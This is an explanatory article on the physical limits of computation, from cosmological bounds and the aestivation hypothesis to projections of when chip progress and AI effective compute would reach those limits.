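Dyson proposed that the society hibernate, staying awake for a fraction of the time proportional to its temperature and radiating heat even while it sleeps. The rate of thought then falls as 1/t²ᵖ and power as 1/t³ᵖ, so p must be greater than 1/3 and at most 1/2. With Dyson's choice of 3/8, the total number of thoughts grows with the fourth root of time, doubling each time the elapsed time grows sixteenfold. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could continue forever on about 6×10³⁰ joules, which the Sun radiates in a few hours.

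The hibernation scheme fails in a universe with a cosmological constant. Krauss and Starkman point out that the society's temperature can't fall below that of the cosmological horizon. Every thought then requires a fixed minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. Ćirković and Radujkov reject hibernation for the same reason in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* (2001).

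Krauss and Starkman also raise an objection that would apply in any expanding universe. The sleepers need an alarm clock to wake them, and one made from a finite number of particles is certain to break eventually, with nobody awake to repair it.

The case against Dyson is weaker if the cosmological constant isn't constant. Cosmologists describe dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 for a cosmological constant. Freese and Kinney show that if w has a fixed value even slightly above −1, the horizon's temperature falls as 1/t, fast enough for Dyson's scheme to work although the expansion still accelerates. If w is below −1, the horizon gets warmer, and Krauss and Starkman's limits become much tighter.

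Freese and Kinney also answer the argument from a finite number of states. In their view, a growing horizon keeps making new, lower-energy states available, so a system never has to reach its lowest one. They admit this is speculative, and they accept that memory stays finite as long as the expansion accelerates, so an immortal society would have to keep forgetting.

### Bostrom's estimate from starlight

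In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a far lower total by estimating how much computation a spacefaring civilisation could perform using the stars it could reach. *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on the book, gives his estimate as at least 10⁸⁵ operations, enough to run 10⁵⁸ human lives as software. That allows 10²⁷ operations per life, or about 3×10¹⁷ per second for a century. An encyclopedia entry by Pablo (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum gives Bostrom's number of reachable stars as 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰.

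The gap of 35 orders of magnitude between this estimate and Krauss and Starkman's comes from differences in energy and temperature. A star like the Sun radiates about 10⁴⁴ joules in its lifetime, so 10²⁰ such stars would provide 10⁶⁴ joules. Krauss and Starkman allow about 3,500 times as much energy because they convert whole masses into radiation. The rest of the gap comes from temperature. Bostrom's total is about 10²¹ operations per joule, which is the Landauer limit for one erasure per operation at roughly 100 kelvin, and Krauss and Starkman's computer is 4×10³¹ times colder than that.

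Bostrom's figure is therefore a cautious minimum for a civilisation that runs ordinary, bit-erasing computers on starlight. Even estimates of this kind vary a lot. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* assumes about 10⁴² operations per second for each star, while Bostrom's total implies about 3×10⁴⁷ when spread over 10²⁰ stars and ten billion years.

### Is it worth waiting for a colder universe?

A civilisation might therefore compute more by saving its energy until the universe cools. Ćirković and Radujkov calculate that the mass of one Sun, converted entirely into energy, could erase 7×10⁶⁹ bits at today's background temperature of 2.7 kelvin. At the horizon's temperature, the same mass could erase 10³⁰ times as many.

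In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) use this to explain why we see no aliens. Advanced civilisations may have spread through space early, secured their supplies and gone to sleep until the universe cools. The paper calls this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot season. The background radiation will take about 1.4 trillion years to cool to the horizon's temperature. By then, the energy in the Earth's mass could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe could today.

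Sandberg and colleagues allow for reversible computing, but they argue that correcting errors and creating blank memory would still use enough energy to make waiting worthwhile.

Waste heat reduces the benefit, because a working civilisation warms itself. Even one spread over a supercluster of galaxies, with a radius of 160 million light years, would be at 2.8×10⁻¹¹ kelvin if it used a single watt. That is ten billion billion times hotter than the horizon. Using the energy more slowly keeps the civilisation colder and so increases the number of erasures. For the ordinary matter of one supercluster, the paper considers three cases:

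| Working temperature | Power | Bits erased in total |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6×10⁻⁶ K | 5.7×10²¹ W | about 10⁹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁸ K | about 10¹⁰ W | about 10⁹³ |
| about 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10⁻⁷⁵ W | about 10¹¹⁵ |

The paper gives 10⁸⁰ for the first case, but the energy and temperature it uses imply 10⁹⁰. The first civilisation finishes in 10³³ years. The second needs almost 6×10⁴⁴ years, and its machinery might not last that long, since protons could start to decay after 10³⁴ years. The third has to wait about 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from one erased bit.

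The Margolus–Levitin bound also applies to such cold machines. A bit with an energy of only kT at the horizon's temperature would need at least about 140 billion years to flip. (Sandberg and colleagues give 380 billion.) The minimum drops to 2×10⁻²¹ seconds if we also count the rest-mass energy of a single electron. Sandberg and colleagues use this second figure to conclude that the bound is not a major obstacle, which assumes that the machine can use rest-mass energy in its logic. They consider signalling a tighter limit, since a message takes 326 million years to cross the supercluster.

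### The case against waiting

Charles Bennett, who showed how to compute without erasing information, was among the critics of this proposal. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) accept the Landauer limit but point out that a civilisation doesn't have to put its entropy into the background radiation.

They argue that the quantity a civilisation uses up is negentropy, the difference between the entropy its resources have now and the most they could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of data, whatever the background temperature.

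Suppose a civilisation has a hot body and a cold one. An ideal engine between them produces work as heat flows from the hot body to the cold one. The civilisation can use this work to erase bits, putting their entropy into the cold body. This can continue until the two bodies reach the same temperature, and none of it involves the background radiation. If the bodies are well insulated, they still hold all their energy afterwards, and it can be used when the background radiation is colder.

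Computing now does not reduce what a civilisation can do later if it keeps its waste heat. Today's universe is full of temperature differences, such as those between hot stars and nearby cold planets and gas. According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting makes sense only when a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference within it.

At that point, waiting does help. Suppose everything the civilisation owns is at one temperature, ten times that of the sky. If it waits until the sky is a hundred times colder than its store, it can erase about 14 times as many bits. A civilisation that used each small temperature difference as soon as it appeared would gain almost nothing from the further cooling, because its store would cool along with the sky. Even here, instead of waiting, the civilisation could enclose some of the background radiation in an insulated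 box and use it as a new cold body.

This reply's thermodynamic argument is convincing, and it removes the main reason for aliens to be asleep today. It doesn't raise Krauss and Starkman's limit on erasures, which already assumes that all the energy ends up as heat at the lowest possible temperature. Bennett and colleagues also warn that their model leaves out much of the real universe, such as the thinning of background radiation and the limits of insulation. A civilisation that had to store its waste heat for a trillion years would depend heavily on insulation.

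## When would Moore's law reach the limits?

Krauss and Starkman turned their ceiling on computation into a date: Moore's law must end within 600 years. Levitin has given 75 to 80 years for the quantum speed limit, and Lloyd 250 years for the one-kilogram computer. All such dates come from a simple formula. If computing power doubles at regular intervals, the time until it reaches a limit is

years left = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ present level)

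The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come.

None of the three physicists published the full calculation. The reconstructions here are inferences, made by working backwards from each date to the numbers that would produce it.

### Levitin's 75 to 80 years

Lev Levitin, who proved the speed limit with Norman Margolus, gave his estimate in an interview in October 2009. According to Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009), he had in mind a perfect quantum computer that would perform ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) times as many operations per second, per unit of energy, as the fastest processors of the day.

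A factor of 10¹⁶ is 53 doublings. They take 80 years at 18 months each and 75 years at 17 months each, so Levitin probably assumed a doubling time of about a year and a half. But the same article describes Moore's law as a doubling about every two years, which matches its figure that the fastest processors had become about 30 times faster in ten years. At that pace, 53 doublings take 106 years, and computers would reach the limit in 2115 instead of the 2080s.

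The gap depends on which energy one counts. A present-day transistor holds about 10⁻¹⁶ joules and switches about 60 million times more slowly than the Margolus–Levitin bound permits for that energy. Closing this gap would take 26 doublings, or 39 years at Levitin's pace. If one counts the energy of the chip's whole mass, the gap is a factor of around 10³¹, and closing it at the same pace would take more than 150 years.

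Engineers could close much of the smaller gap by reducing the energy each transistor holds, even without making it faster, because a transistor with less energy has a lower speed limit. At today's switching time, a transistor that held only the Landauer minimum energy for room temperature would be within a factor of about 1,700 of the bound.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, considered Levitin's estimate of 75 years extremely optimistic. He told Physics Today that Moore's law would probably last no more than another 20 years, until 2029. He accepted the limit but doubted that the doubling would continue long enough to reach it. He called it beautiful that a limit exists, and suspected that a theory of physics that allowed infinitely fast computers would have something wrong with it.

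### Lloyd's 250 years

Lloyd estimated that computers, which performed about 10¹⁰ operations per second in 2000, would take 250 years to match a one-kilogram computer that is forty orders of magnitude faster. This assumed that Moore's law would continue, which he thought "highly unlikely".

Forty orders of magnitude are 133 doublings, which would take 266 years at the two-year pace given at the start of Lloyd's paper. The figure of 250 years probably comes from a later passage, where Lloyd writes that the density of bits in a computer had risen by a factor of 10⁸ in fifty years. At that rate, forty orders of magnitude would take exactly 250 years.

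Igor Markov, a specialist in chip design, writes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) that Lloyd gives Moore's law 150 years. This does not match the date in Lloyd's own text. It would fit Lloyd's slower computer of ordinary matter, which performs 10⁴⁰ operations per second, with a doubling every 18 months.

Lloyd also projected in 2000 that two more decades of exponential improvement would lead to computers that process information at the scale of single atoms. Each transistor on IBM's 2026 chip still takes up enough room for thousands of atoms side by side. Twenty years was too short even by Lloyd's own figures. Chips in 2000 stored about one bit per square micrometre, an area that holds nearly ten million atoms in a single layer. At eight orders of magnitude of improvement every fifty years, reaching one bit per atom would take more than 40 years.

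### Krauss and Starkman's 600 years

The limit of 1.35×10¹²⁰ bits is very nearly 2³⁹⁹. At 18 months each, 399 doublings take 599 years, which gives the published date if computing starts from a single bit. Starting from one bit gives a valid upper bound, because no civilisation could start lower. But 599 years is a poor estimate of the time left, because our civilisation is already far above one bit.

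A better estimate also has to allow for the fact that this limit applies to a total, whereas Moore's law describes a rate. Suppose a civilisation processes R bits per year now and the rate doubles every T years. Its running total reaches a limit of N bits after about

T × log₂(N ln 2 ÷ RT) years

We can estimate a realistic starting rate from the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that their combined computing capacity equals that of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 makes about 1.5×10¹⁹ transistor switches per second. If all these chips ran continuously and erased one bit at every switch, they would process about 7×10³³ bits per year.

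From this starting point, the total reaches the limit after about 430 years if it doubles every 18 months, or 570 years if it doubles every two years. Krauss and Starkman mention both doubling times. Their result would have been 800 years if they had used the two-year doubling time with a single bit as the starting point.

No civilisation could follow this curve to the end, though, because the speed of light would stop the steady doubling long before the 10¹²⁰ bits ran out. When a rate keeps doubling, about half of the total comes in the last doubling period, so the civilisation would have to process about 7×10¹¹⁹ bits in the final 18 months. The limit assumes matter gathered from billions of light years away and a universe that has cooled for more than a trillion years. After 430 years, even machines travelling at the speed of light would have reached only the stars within 430 light years.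 The volume within reach would grow with the cube of the elapsed time, so it would take another 112 years to double, while the curve requires a doubling every 18 months.

### Dates for a 2026 chip

New estimates can start from Nvidia's Rubin processor. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it has 336 billion transistors and performs 50 petaflops, or 5×10¹⁶ floating-point operations per second, on 4-bit numbers. Nvidia specifies 40,000 of these processors for a 100-megawatt data centre, which works out at 2.5 kilowatts each, including supporting equipment.

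To compare the chip with the physical limits, we make two rough assumptions. The first is that a tenth of its transistors switch in each clock cycle and the clock runs as fast as the H100's. Rubin would then make about 6×10¹⁹ switches per second and use 4×10⁻¹⁷ joules for each. The second is that the processor weighs about a kilogram with its packaging and cooling plate, so we can compare it directly with Lloyd's one-kilogram computers. A tenfold error in either assumption would change the results by only 3.3 doublings.

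The table also includes the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips, which is lower than any limit set by basic physics.

| Ceiling | Gap from a 2026 chip | Doublings | Years, doubling every year | Every 2 years | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional chips (operations per joule) | 235 times | 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Landauer limit at 300 K (energy per switch) | 14,000 times | 14 | 14 | 28 | 55 |
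| One kilogram of ordinary matter (operations per second) | 1.6×10²⁰ times | 67 | 67 | 134 | 268 |
| One kilogram of mass-energy (operations per second) | 9×10³⁰ times | 103 | 103 | 206 | 411 |
| Reachable universe (bits in total) | 7×10⁹² years of running | about 307 | 308 | 614 | 1,224 |

The last row, like the others, starts from a single chip. Starting from all the world's AI chips instead removes about 22 doublings, which lowers the middle figure from 614 years to the 570 calculated above.

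The time needed to reach a limit is proportional to the doubling time but grows only with the logarithm of the limit. The limit for mass-energy is 54 billion times as high as the one for ordinary matter, but reaching it takes only about 50 per cent longer. Slowing the doubling from every year to every two years doubles the time. Computers that doubled in speed every two years would reach the mass-energy limit decades before computers that doubled in speed every four years reached the limit for ordinary matter. For the mass-energy limit, a 10 per cent error in the doubling time moves the date as far as a 1,200-fold error in the limit itself.

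It still matters a great deal which kind of ceiling applies, since the rows run from 8 doublings to about 307.

The doubling time may not stay constant. Operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and have doubled every 2.7 years since. Even a gradual slowdown has a large effect over many doublings. If the next doubling took two years and each one after that took 5 per cent longer than the one before, a chip would need about 1,000 years to reach the limit for ordinary matter, instead of the 134 years it would need if every doubling took two years.

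The rows also depend on one another. At constant power, a chip can become faster only by using less energy per operation, and a chip that erases a bit at every switch must stop improving at the Landauer limit, after 14 doublings. More power would not help for long. A kilogram of ordinary matter that performed 10⁴⁰ operations per second and erased a bit each time would give off at least 2.9×10¹⁹ watts, more than a million times humanity's power consumption. The dates for the two one-kilogram computers therefore assume that engineers switch to reversible computing, with extremely few errors, within about 14 doublings.

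### How fast chips were improving in 2025 and 2026

How meaningful these dates are depends on whether computing is still doubling and how fast, and the answer differs for each measure of progress.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, 2025 to 2028 (planned) | 6% | 11 years |
| Operations per joule, leading AI chips | 29–40% | 2–2.7 years |
| 16-bit operations per second per chip | 36% | 2.3 years |
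| Operations per second per dollar, since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 150% | 9 months |

Transistor density, the closest of these to Moore's original observation, has slowed the most. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. Yeap and Lin report that its 2-nanometre process increases chip density by just over 15 per cent over the previous generation. TSMC planned mass production for the second half of 2025. Its next full generation, A14, should reach production in 2028, and TSMC promises just over 20 per cent more logic density than in the 2-nanometre process, whereas at Moore's pace density would rise 2.8-fold in those three years.

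By TSMC's figures, an intermediate process called A16 should increase chip density by up to 10 per cent. TSMC had aimed to have it ready in 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that it has slipped to 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*, TSMC calculates chip density for a design that is half logic, 30 per cent memory and 20 per cent analogue circuits, so a chip with other proportions may gain more or less.

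The number of transistors per processor has nevertheless kept up with Moore's law. The H100 of 2022 has 80 billion, and Rubin has 4.2 times as many four years later, which is a doubling in slightly less than two years. Nvidia managed this partly by joining two large pieces of silicon into one processor. The number of transistors per square millimetre, however, had largely stopped following Moore's law by 2026.

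The Landauer limit concerns energy efficiency, and published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving vary. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives an improvement of roughly 40 per cent a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because growth of 40 per cent a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, and a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of 29 per cent a year. In the page's own example, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 performs about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which gives a doubling time between the two, of 2.5 years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. For whole AI supercomputers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that efficiency improved by 34 per cent a year, doubling every 2.4 years, almost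 entirely because their owners bought more efficient chips.

With a doubling time of 2 to 2.7 years, conventional chips would reach their estimated ceiling in 16 to 21 years. The energy per switch would fall to the Landauer limit in 28 to 37 years, but conventional chips would have stopped improving long before then.

### Gains that cannot be repeated

Some of the recent progress comes from calculating with shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch AI calculates that the performance of AI chips has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, doubling every year and a half, but this figure compares chips that work on numbers of different lengths. Developers have found that AI models can work with less precise numbers, and a chip can process numbers half as long about twice as fast. In a separate comparison using only 16-bit operations, Epoch AI found that performance has grown by 36 per cent a year.

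The Rubin data centre in NVIDIA's specification performs 2×10²¹ operations per second on 4-bit numbers, 12.5 times as many as the 1.6×10²⁰ it performs on 16-bit numbers. Comparing a new chip's 4-bit speed with an old chip's 16-bit speed would therefore show more than three and a half doublings even if the new chip were no faster at the same precision. The numbers used in AI have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and there is little or no room to shrink them further.

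Price trends can also mislead. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more performance each year between 2023 and 2025, after inflation. This measure corrects for precision by multiplying each chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. The estimate uses only 12 quarters of data, so plausible rates range from 36 to 66 per cent. Growth was also uneven, with performance per dollar rising by just 6 per cent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling in a year, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

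Part of a chip's price is profit, which doesn't depend on physics. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. But Google pays its manufacturing partners close to the cost of production, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's high profit margin. If competition forced that margin down, performance per dollar would jump even if the chips stayed the same.

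### More chips and more electricity

The fastest growth comes from buying more hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Buying more chips takes a civilisation closer to the limit for the reachable universe, but it does not bring a kilogram of hardware closer to its own limit, because a second chip does not make the first one faster. The 77 years that the formula gives for a nine-month doubling time is therefore not a valid estimate of when we would reach the one-kilogram limit.

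In the data behind Epoch AI's price figures, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on the AI chips covered in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Spending rose 16-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power bought per quarter rose about 40-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, three quarters of that growth came from higher spending and the rest from better chips.

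More electricity accounts for a similar share of the growth. Since the middle of 2024, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's count, and the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Computing capacity has therefore grown by a factor of 3.3 a year and power capacity by a factor of 2.3, so computing per watt has improved by about 43 per cent a year, which is close to the rate for individual chips. Measured in orders of magnitude, about 70 per cent of the growth in computing came from more power. The figures in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* imply the same share for an earlier period, when power needs doubled every year and efficiency rose by 34 per cent a year.

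The best figures on worldwide electricity use come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that collects energy statistics. Its summary *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the consumption of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that total electricity demand grew by 3 per cent. Data centres that specialise in AI used 50 per cent more electricity than in 2024.

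In the same year, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled, by Epoch AI's estimate. Electricity use grew only 1.5-fold, so computing per unit of electricity appears to have doubled, much faster than chips were improving. The most likely explanation is delay, because Epoch AI counts chips when companies sell them, and a chip may then wait months for a building and a power connection. The two organisations may also differ in what they count as AI. For both reasons, the doubling is not reliable evidence of a leap in efficiency.

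The power needed by the leading AI supercomputer cannot keep doubling every year for long. In March 2025 the leading machine, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. At that rate of growth, by about 2041 a single computer would use as much energy as all of humanity did in 2021. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects only to June 2030, when the leading machine would need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts.

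The IEA expects a slowdown well before then. It projects that electricity use by AI data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, growing by about 25 per cent a year, half the rate of 2025. If efficiency continued to improve by 40 per cent a year, the computing power in use would grow about 1.7-fold a year and double every 15 months. The bottlenecks include grid connections, gas turbines, transformers, and a shortage of fast memory that the IEA expects to last until at least the end of 2027. Money may be another, since data centres now cost more than companies can pay from their own funds.

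Growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since then. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before sales of Rubin chips appear in Nvidia's accounts.

The IEA also reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Better chips account for a small part of this, and most of the rest must come from software. A program that reaches the same answer in fewer operations makes a computer more useful but brings the chip no closer to its physical limits.

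### Loose limits and missed obstacles

In a 2014 review, Markov warns against relying on limits to forecast anything. He considers the bounds derived by Lloyd and by Krauss and Starkman too loose to constrain practical computers. Engineers face much lower limits, some of which turned out to be avoidable, while others took the industry by surprise.

His best example of an avoidable limit comes from optics. Chip makers print circuits with light, and a lens cannot focus light to a spot much smaller than the light's wavelength. For 193-nanometre lasers, the smallest spot should be about 69 nanometres wide. Manufacturers nevertheless used these lasers for the 45-nanometre generation of chips and eventually for the 14-nanometre one. One method was to distort the pattern in advance so that the blurred image had the intended shape. The optical limit was correct, but it applied to printing with a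 single sharp image, which chip makers did not have to do.

Some forecasts of computing progress were too optimistic. The semiconductor industry's official roadmap predicted that processors of the 45-nanometre generation would run at 10 gigahertz, but they ran at 3 to 4. Intel had already cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have been too hard to cool. A separate roadmap from 2004 expected quantum computers with 50 qubits by 2012, but nobody built one in time. Markov thinks the forecasters relied on technical solutions that nobody had developed yet and overlooked important limits.

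The Margolus–Levitin bound is a limit on speed, and extrapolating towards it is difficult because clock speeds have stopped rising. The H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz, below the speeds processors had reached two decades earlier. Its designers gained performance by adding transistors that work in parallel. The doubling time in the formula has been infinite since about 2004 if the formula is applied to the switching rate of a single transistor.

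The limit that Markov considers reasonably tight comes from Fisher's 1988 result on signalling. In t steps, a signal can reach a region of space whose volume grows as t³, and each processor in that region can do at most t steps of work. So no more than about t⁴ steps of work can contribute to an answer produced in t steps. A calculation that takes 10¹² steps on one processor therefore needs at least about 1,000 steps on any three-dimensional machine, however many processors it has. On a flat chip the exponent is 3, and the minimum is 10,000 steps. Unlike the energy limits, this one resembles a problem that chip designers already face. In the fast chips that Markov describes, 50 to 80 per cent of the logic gates did no logic and only boosted signals along the wires.

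When Markov wrote, the industry consensus was that Moore's law would end in 10 to 20 years, between 2024 and 2034, for economic as well as technical reasons. That range includes Aaronson's forecast of 2029. Neither of these short-term forecasts was based on a fundamental limit, and both have done well so far, as TSMC plans to increase transistor density by about 20 per cent between 2025 and 2028.

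## What the limits imply for superintelligence

A superintelligence would be a machine that far surpasses the best human minds at almost every intellectual task. Some writers think the gap between present chips and the physical limits leaves room for such a machine to develop. Others see the limits as a reason to doubt that a machine could ever far surpass humans.

Physical limits mean that growth in computing must end, and both camps accept this. The limits don't establish that it will end soon or near the human level, which depends on how efficient brains already are, how much software can improve and how quickly machines can design better machines.

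### Kurzweil's cold computer

In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books helped popularize the idea of superintelligence, estimated that a one-kilogram "cold" computer could perform at most 10⁴² calculations per second, and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹. Using the lower brain estimate, the computer would have 10¹⁶ times the capacity of all human brains combined. Kurzweil expected a limit of about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second for a universe full of computers, but thought it so high that it might look infinite to us.

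The figure for one kilogram is probably too high for solid matter. Lloyd's estimate is 10⁴⁰ operations per second, and at a hundred times that rate the bits would flip fast enough to break chemical bonds. The machine could also stay cold only if it erased almost no bits. But lowering the figure by two orders of magnitude hardly affects the argument, because the margin is 26 orders of magnitude.

The inference from calculations to minds is weaker. Nvidia's Rubin processor performs 5×10¹⁶ operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so by Kurzweil's lower figure it already has the capacity of five brains. But what it can do with that capacity depends on its memory and, above all, its software.

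### Fast thought in a slow world

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Sandberg identifies switching as a part of a fast machine that can still get much faster. He estimates that present computers are about five orders of magnitude below the rate at which molecules would break apart.

He also fitted S-shaped curves, which eventually level off, to the history of computing power per dollar. The median curve allowed for 20 more orders of magnitude of growth, and 95 per cent of the curves allowed for at least five. These numbers deserve little weight, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost the same whether it levels off soon or late, so the data provide little evidence of how high the ceiling is.

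Radio waves travel at nearly the speed of light, and pulses in optical fibre at about 70 per cent of it, so no invention will get a message across the Atlantic much faster than today. Engineers can still send more data at once, but if the capacity of internet connections kept growing by 50 per cent a year, it would reach its physical limit before 2100.

Sensing gets harder as a machine speeds up, because only so much light and sound reaches it per second. Suppose a camera pixel receives a million photons per second. At a thousand pictures per second, it collects about a thousand photons per picture, with random noise of about 3 per cent. At a million pictures per second, it collects one photon per picture on average, and often none.

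Acting is slower still. If a robot arm takes half a second to move, a mind running a million times faster than ours would experience the movement as lasting almost six days. Extra speed therefore helps most with problems such as mathematics, where a machine already has all the information it needs, and least where it has to wait for an experiment.

### How much room Forethought finds

The most detailed estimate of how much further AI can progress comes from *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a self-described rough research note from the research organisation Forethought. It adds up the possible gains from better software, better chips and more chips, and measures them in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

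Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude. They put a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ floating-point operations and assumed that training GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would take 10²⁹. If each of those operations were as useful as one in a brain, humans would learn with 100,000 times less computation, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Software might also learn more efficiently than the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, have to coordinate through language, and have brains that evolved through blind search. Davidson and colleagues allow another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for these inefficiencies, which gives 9 to 17 in all, and they take the midpoint of 13.

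The starting point of 10²⁹ operations now looks too high. All the world's AI chips, equivalent to about 15 million H100s, would have to run at full speed for eleven weeks to perform that many. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, which almost certainly used far fewer. If a system as capable as a person needed only 10²⁷ operations, the gap to human learning would be three orders of magnitude instead of five. The allowance for beating the brain is even less certain, because nobody has built anything that learns better than a brain at every kind of task with as little computation.

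The energy efficiency of chips could improve by about 2 orders of magnitude, or by about 6 if they come near the Landauer limit. The lower figure is the 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues expect from conventional chips. The higher one is based on a calculation by Davidson and colleagues. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it loses at least 8 bits, which they round up to 10. At room temperature, the Landauer limit then allows about 3×10¹⁹ operations per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude more than today's figure of about 10¹³.

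Ten erasures per operation is very few for an ordinary circuit, which also discards its intermediate results. Ho and colleagues' estimate for an efficient chip, scaled up to 8 bits, is roughly 120 to 12,000 switches per operation. If every switch erased a bit, chips could gain only 3.5 to 5.5 orders of magnitude, and protecting the bits from noise would reduce that gain by almost two orders of magnitude. A gain of six orders of magnitude therefore assumes that chips use a good deal of reversible logic. The ceiling could be higher with fully reversible chips (see the note).

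When Davidson and colleagues published their note, AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. They suppose that this share could grow a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases would power about 300,000 times as many chips, a gain of about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing the Sun's entire output from space would add another factor of a billion, bringing the total to about 14 orders of magnitude.

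The total is about 24 orders of magnitude with energy collected on Earth and 33 with all the Sun's light. The Margolus–Levitin bound does not affect these figures, because the energy supply would limit the machines long before the bound did. If machines at room temperature used all the Sun's light to erase bits, they could erase about 1.3×10⁴⁷ per second. To switch that fast, the theorem requires them to hold a total of only 2×10¹³ joules, the energy in a quarter of a gram of matter.

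### Revisions since the first estimate

A month later, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the same three authors, lowered the software figure to about 12 in its body, though its summary still gives 13. The totals fell to about 23 and 32. The paper also translated effective compute into capability. A thousandfold increase has recently produced one step as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so software could provide four more such steps, better chips two, and more chips between two and five. This assumes that the relationship holds far outside the observed range.

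The uncertainty is larger than the sum suggests. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a related forecast, includes an estimate of the software limit. In an online discussion of the forecast, the person who made that estimate conceded that the true uncertainty was far wider than the range in the simulation, and thought that a week of research and interviews with experts might improve the estimate substantially.

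The estimate had not become much firmer by September 2026. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Davidson, write that AI progress must eventually meet computational and physical limits, but that the distance to them is uncertain. Effective compute was growing about tenfold a year when Forethought published its first estimate in February 2025. At that pace, developers would have covered almost two orders of magnitude of that distance by the end of 2026.

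### From orders of magnitude to years

The estimates leave room for about 20 to 30 orders of magnitude of growth in computing, or 66 to 100 doublings. How long that growth could last depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time for 20 orders of magnitude | Time for 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (Moore's law) | 1.4-fold | 133 years | 199 years |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 66 years | 100 years |
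| 3.6 months (effective compute, early 2025) | 10-fold | 20 years | 30 years |
| 1 day (suggested theoretical maximum) | – | 66 days | 100 days |

The growth in the third row can't simply continue, since much of it came from spending more money and building larger data centres. The last row comes from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, where Davidson and colleagues ask how fast progress could possibly become. For software, they note that developers can add and test some improvements to a finished model within a day. For hardware, they use the example of the fruit fly, which grows from egg to adult in a week and lays up to a hundred eggs a day, so the number of brains in a population can double in days.

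Flies show that matter can organise itself into small computers that fast. But a fly's brain runs only one kind of program, and Davidson and colleagues say that a general-purpose machine might take longer to copy itself. A chip factory takes years to build. The one-day figure is a guess at what physics permits rather than a forecast.

### Searching through every possibility

More operations help little with a problem that a machine can solve only by trying every answer. If the answer is n bits long, like an encryption key or a list of n yes-or-no choices, there are 2ⁿ candidates, so each extra bit doubles the work. A machine that can perform N operations, and tests one candidate per operation, can find answers up to log₂ N bits long.

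| Machine | Operations | Longest answer |
|---|---|---|
| One Rubin processor in one second | 6×10¹⁹ | 66 bits |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter in one second | 10⁴⁰ | 133 bits |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer in one second | 5.4×10⁵⁰ | 169 bits |
| Everything within our cosmic horizon in one second | 2.3×10¹⁰³ | 343 bits |
| The observable universe since the Big Bang | 10¹²⁰ | 399 bits |

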